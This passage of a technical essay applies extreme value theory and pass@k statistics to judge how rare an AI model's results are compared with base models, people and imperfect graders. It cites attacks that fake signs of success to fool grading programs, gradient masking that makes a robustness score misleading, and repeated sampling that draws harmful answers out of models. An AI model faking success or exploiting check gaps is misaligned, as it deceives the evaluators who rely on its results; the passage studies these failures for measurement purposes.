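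The standard errors above also assume independent draws. If 100 scores above the threshold come from 25 paraphrases of each of four requests, they may provide little more information about the tail than four scores would. The standard error of the shape would then be nearer 0.5 than 0.1. One remedy is to keep only the highest score for each request, although the result then describes the rarity of requests rather than of wordings.

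Finally, the process that produces the scores can change at a point beyond the data. Suppose the score is the length of a model's answer. Up to 10,000 tokens, long answers may come from hard questions, and their frequency may fall smoothly. Beyond that, most answers might come from a model stuck repeating itself, which rarely stops once it starts, so the tail becomes much heavier. The tail then ends abruptly at the maximum length the interface allows. A curve fitted to answers below 10,000 tokens would miss both changes. Knowing how the system works helps more here than improving the fit. The same problem can arise in extrapolating from human scores, which a later section covers.

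### The CLEVER robustness score

An earlier use of extreme value theory on neural networks shows how a good fit can hide such a change. Tiny alterations to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually measured a classifier's resistance by attacking it and recording the smallest alteration that worked. But a better attack might succeed with a smaller one, so this gives only an upper limit on the alteration needed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate a lower limit without running any attack.

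A classifier's output can't change faster than its steepest slope allows. Suppose the output for the correct label is 10 points above the output for another label, and this margin never falls by more than 20 points per unit of distance near the image. Then any change to the image smaller than half a unit (10/20) must leave the label the same.

The hard part is finding the steepest slope. Weng and colleagues sampled 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image, calculated the slope at every point, and kept the steepest in each batch. They assumed the slope has an upper limit, so the 500 maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution. They fitted this distribution to the maxima and used its upper endpoint as the estimate of the steepest slope.

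The fitted distribution passed a standard statistical test for nearly all the images. For two of the three large image classifiers that Weng and colleagues tested, the score was below the smallest alteration found by attacks for at least 96% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, the score was higher than the alteration found by one attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. A true lower limit can't be higher than a successful alteration, so the fit had underestimated the steepest slope for those images. They note that the differences were fairly small.

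*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case where the error is unlimited. Each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches a classifier that is easy to fool. The labels hardly change, and the classifier remains about as easy to fool as before. But its output is now flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts. Randomly sampled points almost always land on the flat parts, so every measured slope is zero, and CLEVER rates the classifier as highly robust.

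CLEVER's theory excludes sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points will still almost never land on one. Like the agent's shortcut, the ramps are a rare component missing from the sample, and they contain all the slopes that matter.

Goodfellow's summary was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also objected that the method gives no sign when it fails. Rounding inside a computer can flatten slopes by accident, and someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the slopes have vanished.

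A later paper on the method, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), replied that CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs, before the final step converts them to probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes. It accepted that staircase layers remained a concern, because automatic methods can't calculate a useful slope for them. An evaluator who knows about such a layer can remove it or work around it, but the reply doesn't help one who doesn't know, which was Goodfellow's concern.

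## Comparing a trained model with its base model

Developers have improved language models' mathematics and programming largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more likely. The model before this training is called the *base model*. Using it as the baseline, we can ask how far into its tail the trained model's solutions lie. For a single problem, p is the chance that one answer from the base model is correct. At a depth of 3 bits, the base model already solved the problem about once in eight attempts, and training only made it more reliable. At 40 bits, a correct answer would take about a trillion attempts on average, so nobody would have found one by sampling from the base model.

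### Counting with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and benchmark results average this over all the problems. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. The standard method, which Yue, Chen and colleagues used in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), draws a larger number n, counts the correct answers c, and calculates

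1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of these groups that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ curves downwards as p rises. The better estimator is unbiased, but it works only up to k = n.

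Pass@k is closely related to depth. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of attempts. These are the problems at most log₂(1/τ) bits deep. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, and for large k nearly all the weight falls on values of τ no larger than a few times 1/k. Pass@1,024 is therefore roughly the share of problems less than 10 bits deep, although the cutoff is gradual and a problem exactly 10 bits deep counts as 0.63 of a solved problem.

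### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

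This crossover shows that the trained models stopped solving some problems, but not how deep their remaining solutions lie. The lists of solved problems are more useful for that. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, at least once in 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The trained model's solutions were therefore probably no more than about 10 bits deep, although a single success in 1,024 attempts is compatible with up to 15 bits.

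#### Lucky answers

A base model can also get a right answer by luck. Dragoi and colleagues cite a set of probability problems with only about 30 possible answers, all of which a base model solved at least once in 8,192 attempts. A correct guess among 30 equally likely answers has a depth of only 4.9 bits, so a shallow solution doesn't necessarily mean that the base model could work out the answer.

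Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school maths problems it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base at every k up to 1,024. If 2% of the base model's answers are right but only a tenth of those have sound reasoning, the stricter score raises the depth from 5.6 to 9.0 bits. Scoring only the final answer is still better when a lucky answer is as useful as a reasoned one, as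 with a working password.

#### Token limits and lost problems

An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the limit on answer length can decide which model looks better. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its base model on 1,000 problems. The base model overtook DeepScaleR with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but never with a limit of 8,000, which cut off 31% of the base model's answers. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, similarly found that across 20 trained models, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1 when limits were tight.

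Chance can also produce an apparent crossover. Chen Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits, including four from Yue and colleagues' study. Only one had a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer supported after correcting for the number of models tested. The evidence was clearer on 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit, where two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base models but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 percentage points with one attempt and trailed it by 2.0 with 128.

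In each of the two smaller models, 33 problems account for the whole loss. The base model solved each at least once in 128 attempts, but the trained model never did, usually because it kept giving the same wrong answer. Training can affect equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, a depth of 3.2 bits. After training, one of the two models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second.

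*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable if each of a model's strategies is the only one that works on certain problems, because making one strategy more likely makes another less likely. The theorem doesn't apply if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem.

#### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most reinforcement learning stops too early to find anything new. *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on several kinds of task. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared this model and other trained models with their base models, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem.

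| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model solves | Only the base solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL gained the most problems but also lost the most. Much of its improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

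The 48 new problems are the best candidates for solutions deep in the base model's tail, but zero successes give only a lower bound on how deep. By the 3/n rule, that bound is 8.4 bits after 1,024 failures and 12.4 bits after 16,384. With thousands of problems, the base model will also have missed some that are shallower than the bound by chance.

Smaller samples are even weaker evidence that a base model cannot solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that models learned to solve some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. On a problem 10 bits deep, a base model would fail 256 times in a row 78% of the time. Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its base had failed eight times. Eight straight failures are compatible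 with a success rate of up to 31%. After more sampling and a reading of the answers, only five of the 144 still counted as newly solved.

The best evidence for new abilities may come from agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained over many turns stayed ahead of their base models as k grew. The training mainly helped them recover from mistakes. Their lead shrank, and on some tasks disappeared, when the agents had only a few turns.

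### The trained model as a proposal

Even with 16,384 attempts, an evaluator can't measure depths much beyond 14 bits. An evaluator who has the weights of both models can go further by using the trained model as an importance-sampling proposal for its base model. The importance weight of a correct answer is its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model, and both probabilities must reflect the sampling settings in use. The trained model succeeds often, so it wastes few draws. The evaluator also avoids training a separate proposal for each event, which Yang and colleagues had to do.

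#### One solution among many

The simplest estimate of depth is the improbability, under the base model, of a single solution from the trained model. This estimate can be far too high. Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of trained models' answers under the base model, which is one divided by the geometric average of the token probabilities. The perplexity was low, in the range of answers that the base model itself tends to give. Yet even with a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 2⁻²⁶³. The base model's own answers are individually about as improbable, because it can word an answer in so many ways.

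Suppose the base model solves a problem half the time, through 2³⁰⁰ equally likely texts, and the trained model always writes the same one of them. That text has a probability of 2⁻³⁰¹ under the base model, but the true depth of solving the problem is 1 bit. Drawing more answers from the trained model doesn't help, because every draw has the same weight. The importance sampling estimate stays at 301 bits, with no visible error and a perfect effective sample size.

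Real ratios can be about this large. For successful runs on command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues report an average log ratio of 228 between the trained agent's probability and the base model's, which is 329 bits if the logarithms are natural. They suggest this difference helps explain why trained agents can solve tasks that their base models don't. But the ratio is for particular runs, including the exact wording of the agent's reasoning, so it gives only an upper limit on the depth of completing the task (apart from a small correction for failed runs).

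Such ratios can build up from modest changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the positions where a trained model and its base model differed most. With one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens there had a probability below 1% under the base model, and with another almost none did. But if, at 50 positions, the trained model always picks a token that the base model picks a tenth of the time, the ratio reaches 166 bits.

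#### Solutions the trained model no longer writes

If the trained model's outputs account for only a fraction f of the base model's chance of success, the estimated depth is typically too high by log₂(1/f) bits. Losing a few methods adds little error. If the trained model keeps only one of four equally common methods, but words it as the base model would, the estimate is 2 bits too high. But narrowing the wording at every step can add hundreds of bits.

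In 14 of 15 comparisons, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that models produced fewer distinct kinds of correct solution after training. On one set of 128 Python problems, the base model solved 73 in more than one way, while one trained version did so for only 22.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared early and late stages of training on arithmetic puzzles. In the late stage, each token in the opening of a valid alternative solution was 90 times less likely (4.5 nats), but the probability of the remaining steps hardly changed. If an opening had three such tokens, the late model would start that alternative about 700,000 times less often than the early one. An early version of the trained model may therefore be a better proposal distribution than the final one, even if it succeeds less often.

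The method fails on problems like the 33 that Chen Yang identified. The trained model never solves them, so the estimated depth is infinite, although the base model solved each one within 128 attempts. An evaluator can test the method on shallow problems, where sampling directly from the base model gives the depth, before trusting it on deep ones.

### Depth and divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a trained model to its base is the average log ratio over all the trained model's answers. For a problem that the trained model always solves, the divergence in bits is

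depth + the divergence from the trained model to the base model conditioned on success.

The second term measures how far training has narrowed the choice among correct answers. In the example with 2³⁰⁰ texts, the divergence is 301 bits, of which 1 comes from depth and 300 from narrowing.

The divergence can also be much smaller than the depth if the trained model rarely succeeds. Suppose it solves a 40-bit problem in 1% of attempts and otherwise behaves like the base model. The divergence is only 0.32 bits, because it is an average over all attempts, including the failures.

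Selecting the best of n answers allows an exact comparison. Assume there are no ties, and let v be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, and it could be any of the n draws, so selection makes it n × vⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers, or

ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln v).

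For the winner, −ln v behaves like the time of the first ring among the n alarm clocks from the first section, so it averages 1/n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, the limit that Mroueh proved. The winner's depth corresponds to the last ring, so on average it is larger than the divergence.

The formula is only an upper limit for a language model, because the model can give the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also proves this limit. If the base model nearly always gives the same answer, the divergence is close to zero however large n is.

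This limit shows how much a small divergence can improve a model's results. On held-out competition problems, Yue and colleagues' base model had a pass@256 of 69%, so someone with a perfect checker could solve 69% of the problems by selecting among 256 answers. This selection would produce a divergence of at most 6.6 bits per problem. None of the models they trained with six reinforcement learning methods solved more than about 28% in one attempt, although a trained model does not need a checker when it is used.

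### Extrapolating pass@k

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−pk), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The average failure rate over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes this to a small fraction of extremely hard problems. The easy problems are soon solved, so as k grows, the average depends on harder and harder ones.

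For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). More generally, if the share of problems with a success probability below p is proportional to pᵃ for small p, the failure rate is roughly proportional to k⁻ᵃ. The share of problems deeper than b bits is then proportional to 2⁻ᵃᵇ, so the depths have an exponential tail. With a = 0.3, each doubling of the number of attempts removes only 19% of the remaining failures.

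Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the exponent a from the distribution of single-attempt success rates instead of fitting the pass@k curve. This reduced the relative error about tenfold, or gave the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to predict pass@k itself by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates p and averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it. Both approaches must assume the form of the distribution near zero, where a small sample contains almost no successes.

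Chen Yang tested how far such predictions hold. He trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and a fifth on written solutions, and fitted a flexible distribution of success rates to 256 answers per problem. The fit predicted that the base model would overtake the four reinforcement-learning versions at k between 196 and 321, and it did so between 178 and 234. When he then drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest problems, the base model still led those four by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 but trailed the fifth by 24.

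The predictions for k = 4,096 were too imprecise to settle these comparisons. Their 90% intervals contained all the true differences but were about ten times as wide as those differences, and the central predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five models. A problem with a success probability of 10⁻³ and one with 10⁻⁵ will usually both go unsolved in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

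## Comparing an AI with a small sample of people

People are the hardest baseline to measure. Importance sampling and splitting don't work on them, and they can't attempt a task afresh because they remember having tried it. That leaves counting and extrapolation, usually from a handful of results.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose an AI beats all n people in a random sample from some population. At 95% confidence, the largest share p of the population that could do at least as well as the AI is

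p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact form of the 3/n rule, which is too rough for very small samples.

| People beaten | Largest share that could match the AI (95%) | Floor on depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.4 bits |
| 3 | 63% | 0.7 bits |
| 5 | 45% | 1.1 bits |
| 24 | 11.7% | 3.1 bits |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.1 bits |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| 3,066 | 0.1% | 10 bits |

The AI's margin of victory doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that scores ten times as high as the best of 24 people gets the same 3.1 bits as one that barely beats that person. Converting the margin into bits requires an assumption about how human scores are distributed.

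In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) gave 11 detective puzzles to five computer science students and several AI models. GPT-5 scored 2.10, while the students averaged 1.43 and the best of them scored 1.80. Assuming human scores were normally distributed, they put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, a depth of 5.6 bits. They resampled the people, questions and model runs to get a 95% interval from the 86th to the 100th percentile.

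Even that interval is probably too narrow, because resampling five people understates how uncertain their spread is. If the scores are normal, the standard formula for a small normal sample gives a lower limit at about the 71st percentile, or 1.8 bits. Without the normal assumption, the lower limit is 1.1 bits.

### What TasteVal's 2.3 means

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. The model describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single processor, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same coding agent and the same limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts.

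The 24 human runs were spread over eight tasks, with at least two people on each and three on average. Beating everyone on a task therefore gives a floor of only 0.7 bits if three people tried it and 0.4 if two did. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, which leaves at most 22 people to compare it with. If it had beaten all 22, the floor would be 3.0 bits for the average share of experts who could match it. But the published 2.3 is an average of ratios that often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 beat every expert.

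The 2.3 is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert attempt ends at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 17.4, the ratio is 2.3. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the time the expert took to reach the model's score. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged these ratios over several runs per task and then over tasks. For the newest models, they measured the ratio against an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result to expert units. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5's final results were closer to the experts', and its improvement over a naive solution was 1.14 times the best expert's.

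How rare such efficiency is among experts depends on how much they differ. Suppose their efficiency follows a log-normal distribution, and the best of the three experts is typical for the best of three. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, an efficiency 2.3 times the best expert's has a depth of 3.1 bits. The depth rises to 5.6 bits if one standard deviation is a factor of two, and to 15.1 bits if it is a factor of 1.3. Jaffe and Sherburn saw large variation among the experts, which favours the lower depths, but two or three people per task are too few to measure the spread.

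### Contests and rankings

Contests can supply thousands of human attempts at the same task. If an AI beats all 10,000 entrants, the floor on its depth is 11.7 bits. If ten of the 10,000 do at least as well as the AI, its estimated depth is 10 bits, with a typical error of about half a bit.

Rankings can also make a few opponents informative, because an AI that regularly beats the top-ranked player would probably beat most of the players below as well. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays an online strategy game. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during its time on the ladder, and won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the game's community regards as the best ever. The ten rankings count some of the same games, so they aren't independent tests. This player won about a quarter of the games, so the agent's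 long-run strength is much rarer among humans than its result in any single game.

A lead in rating points doesn't measure how far into the tail a player lies. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, whether one player in ten or one in a million is that strong. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (Leonelli, 2026) avoids this problem when comparing tennis players from different decades. It sets the threshold for dominance by how many players exceed it on average, so it compares how rare players were among their contemporaries.

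The main weakness of contests is that people choose whether to enter. By Bayes' rule, the depth relative to the wider population is

depth among entrants + log₂(share of equally good people who enter / share of all people who enter).

Suppose 10,000 of a million programmers enter a contest, and ten of them match the AI. That is one entrant in 1,000, so the AI's depth among entrants is about 10 bits. If every programmer who can match the AI enters, only ten in a million can do so, and its depth among all programmers is about 16.6 bits. If strong programmers are no more likely to enter than others, the estimate for all programmers stays at about 10 bits. It is lower if the best programmers are less likely to enter, perhaps because they are busy.

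Entrants may also choose which problems to attempt. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), people submitted solutions to between one and ten of the ten mathematics problems, and chose and reported their own tools. The share of submissions to a problem that were correct therefore covers only people who thought they had something worth submitting, with whatever help they used. That share could be far higher than the share of mathematicians who would solve the problem if asked.

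### How far athletic records can be extrapolated

Sport offers some of the best data for extending a human distribution beyond its highest scores. *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006) examines both what the ultimate record in an event is and how good the current record is. The second question is close to asking how far into the tail the current record lies. Tilburg University announced a limit of 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres. The data for that event were the personal bests of 970 men, the fastest of which was 9.78 seconds.

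Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, repeated the analysis with 25,244 times from 5,618 men, using up to five annual bests for each. They estimated the limit at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 below Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, with a 95% bound of 9.49. For women, the estimate was 10.34 seconds and the bound 10.20, compared with a record of 10.49. The men's estimate rose by 0.27 seconds from the earlier analysis, more than ten times the gap between the record and the new limit.

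A small error in the limit causes a large error in depth. Using the fastest 5% of men's times, Einmahl and He estimated a shape parameter of about −0.20 and a limit of 9.54 seconds. With that shape, halving the gap between a runner's speed and the limiting speed adds five bits of depth. The fitted curve, which starts at the 970th fastest time, 10.09 seconds, gives Bolt's record a depth of about 24 bits. If the limit is instead 9.47 seconds, the fit's 95% bound, and the shape is the same, the depth is about 17 bits.

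As a rough check by counting, Bolt's record is the fastest of 25,244 times, which suggests a depth of about 15 bits. If the depth were really 24 bits, at most about one in 600 data sets of this size would contain a time that fast. So the curve probably overstates the depth even at a score that someone has reached. One reason may be that the fastest times come from a few exceptional athletes who differ from the rest of the field. All these depths are relative to the annual bests of elite sprinters, not to people in general.

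Some records understate what people can do. In weightlifting, athletes choose the weight before each of three attempts, and the official result is the heaviest successful lift. Someone who lifts 185 kilograms and then fails at 190 might have managed 188. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) used 117,892 attempts to estimate athletes' hidden maximum strength. For men weighing 110 kilograms, the estimated ceiling was 1% to 3% above the heaviest lifts. For women weighing 86 kilograms, it was 12% and 16% above them in the two types of lift. When the estimates used only the best lifts instead of all attempts, the men's ceilings were 6 and 12 kilograms higher. Even the full set of attempts contained little information about how far below their limits athletes set their weights, so the model required outside evidence on how much a lifter varies between attempts.

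AI evaluations have a similar problem when people stop as soon as they reach a pass mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that people aimed for a threshold score on one set of tasks, while those on RE-Bench had eight hours to score as high as they could. Only data like RE-Bench's are suitable for fitting a tail.

### Unequal time, pay, tools and attempts

Too little time, poor motivation or missing tools can lower human scores and make the AI's result look further into the tail than it is. Help from AI can raise human scores and make the AI's result look less extreme. RE-Bench participants could use AI tools, so the same paper warns that their scores may be too high as a measure of unaided people.

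Paying for correct answers may improve performance less than one would expect, at least on short questions. When *ChatBench* (2025) paid online workers for correct answers, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by only three percentage points between two pilot studies. Performance on longer tasks may depend more on motivation. Leelawat and Griffin paid their students by the hour and doubled the pay of the best solver of each case. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, planned 10 to 12 hours of work per person and acknowledged as a limitation that it paid by the hour without a bonus. An advantage of its design over TasteVal's is that all 50 people do all 24 tasks, so an AI that beats everyone on any one task gets a floor of 4.1 bits.

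The number of attempts needs to match too. In TasteVal, a human run cost an average of $9,123 and an Opus 5.5 run $282, so one human run cost as much as about 32 runs of the model. If an AI's results had the same distribution as the experts', the best of its 32 runs would still have an average depth of 5.9 bits, by the formula for the best of n draws in the first section. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this by averaging over the model's runs, while taking the best human attempt on each task. Comparing the best of an AI's 32 runs with single human attempts would be a useful measure of what a given budget buys, but it would not measure the depth of a typical run.

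*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any likely bias in the sample. They should also report the time allowed, the resources, the incentives and any differences from the AI's test. This information lets readers judge whether the people had a fair chance, but it can't make up for a small sample. The standard's example of good reporting has 15 experts, and beating all of them would give a floor of only 2.5 bits.

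Researchers agree less about whom to test. McCaslin and colleagues think experts are often the most informative comparison for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. This choice can affect the result more than any other part of the design. If one adult in 10,000 is a virologist and only virologists can answer a question, a correct answer has a depth of 13.3 bits among adults and almost none among virologists.

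### Results that no person has achieved

If nobody has ever achieved a result, the number of people who tried still gives a floor on its depth. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 200 specialists in online experiments tried to predict the outcomes of eight real experiments. Nobody won the prize for getting six right, so the depth of six right answers is at least 6.1 bits. The average participant got 29% right, and if every answer were an independent guess at that rate, the depth would be 6.8 bits.

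For an open problem in mathematics, nobody knows how many people have seriously tried. The floor is 1.9 bits if ten people have tried and failed, and 11.7 bits if 10,000 have. Someone who spends an afternoon on the problem is also not comparable with someone who spends a career on it.

One remedy is to count effort instead of people. Suppose specialists have spent 300 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and that each year has the same independent chance of success. The floor is then 6.7 bits for one researcher-year of work, 3.4 bits for ten, and 0.7 bits for 100. If an AI solved the problem with the equivalent of 100 researcher-years of work, it should be compared with humans doing the same amount of work. Its floor is then 0.7 bits, the same as for beating three people, because 300 researcher-years contain only three attempts of that length.

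Selection lowers the floor a little further, because people notice when an AI solves an open problem, and some problems are still open only because the people who tried them were unlucky. To allow for a choice among 1,000 equally well-studied problems, we can divide the 5% error rate by 1,000. This replaces the 3 in the 3/n rule with 9.9 and lowers the floor by 1.7 bits.

A more serious difficulty is that people who share an approach tend to fail together. In a separate test in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, 15 experts predicted the results of online experiments. They agreed so often that they amounted to fewer than two independent judges, and their majority vote was right in only 24 of 50 cases. A group of mathematicians who all learned the same methods may likewise provide far fewer independent attempts than it has members. Their failures are good evidence that the problem is hard to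 solve with those methods, but don't help much in estimating how often someone would find a different method.

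## Grader errors and how tail estimates are tested

Almost every estimate so far relies on a grader to decide which results count. Suppose the true tail probability is one in a million, a depth of 19.9 bits, and the grader wrongly accepts one failure in 10,000. Direct sampling then converges on about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 13.3 bits. More samples make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Only about one in a hundred accepted results is genuine.

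In general, if the grader accepts a share s of genuine successes and a share e of failures, the estimate converges on

s × p + e × (1 − p).

The false acceptance rate e sets a floor on the estimated probability, so nobody can measure a depth much beyond −log₂ e without correcting for it. Wrong rejections usually matter less. A grader that rejects half of all genuine successes adds one bit to the estimated depth, and one that rejects 90% adds 3.3 bits. False acceptances make the estimated depth too small, while most of the sampling errors in earlier sections make it too large, so the two can partly cancel and produce a plausible estimate.

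In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same argument about models that keep writing answers until one passes a test. Resampling can't lower the chance that the test accepts a wrong answer. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The share of accepted solutions that are wrong grows with depth, even on shallow problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked maths solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% of the solutions incorrect when a model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the hardest group judged only 13% and 24% incorrect.

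### How often graders err

A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to e, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's grading of Korean exam answers with exact matching on 70,431 answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of them, and GPT-5 accepted another 0.50% that exact matching rejected. If nine in ten of all the answers were right, that 0.50% would be 5% of the wrong ones. These answers were also easy to grade, because every answer was a whole number and GPT-5 had the answer key.

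*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programs that check agents' work on 222 tasks, then tested the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. Some of these cases were attacks that exploit gaps in the checks or fake signs of success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies. The table converts some of these rates into the greatest depth an evaluator could measure without correction.

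| Grader | Failures it wrongly accepts | Greatest measurable depth |
|---|---|---|
| A language model grading school maths answers | 33.6% | 1.6 bits |
| Programs by Claude Opus 4.8, against attacks | 13.5% | 2.9 bits |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra, against attacks | 7.4% | 3.8 bits |
| Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, against attacks | 0.8% | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-5 grading whole-number answers | At least 0.50% | At most 7.6 bits |

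On the same school maths problems as in the first row, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra's grading programs had the best overall score in the common test setup, yet they accepted only 67.4% of valid solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything, including the reference solution. A grader like that makes every task appear infinitely far into the tail, because no baseline attempt can pass.

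To measure e, an evaluator can give the grader results that are known to be failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that e is below one in a million takes three million known failures, and the grader must accept none of them. The failures also have to resemble the ones the baseline produces.

This matters for Angell and colleagues' finding that models eventually answer many harmful requests if asked 10,000 times. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the same grader had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages, but it also notes that ratings were more common towards the harmless end, which fits the counts.) Many of those answers came from deliberate attacks, which can distort a model's writing, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to plain requests.

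If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The grader's real error rate must have been lower for Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of requests to that model had any flagged answer. If the error rate was the same for every request, it was at most about one in 50,000. Angell and colleagues list grader error among their limitations. One of their estimates, 5.0 × 10⁻¹², is far below any rate at which someone could test the grader.

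### Passing without doing the task

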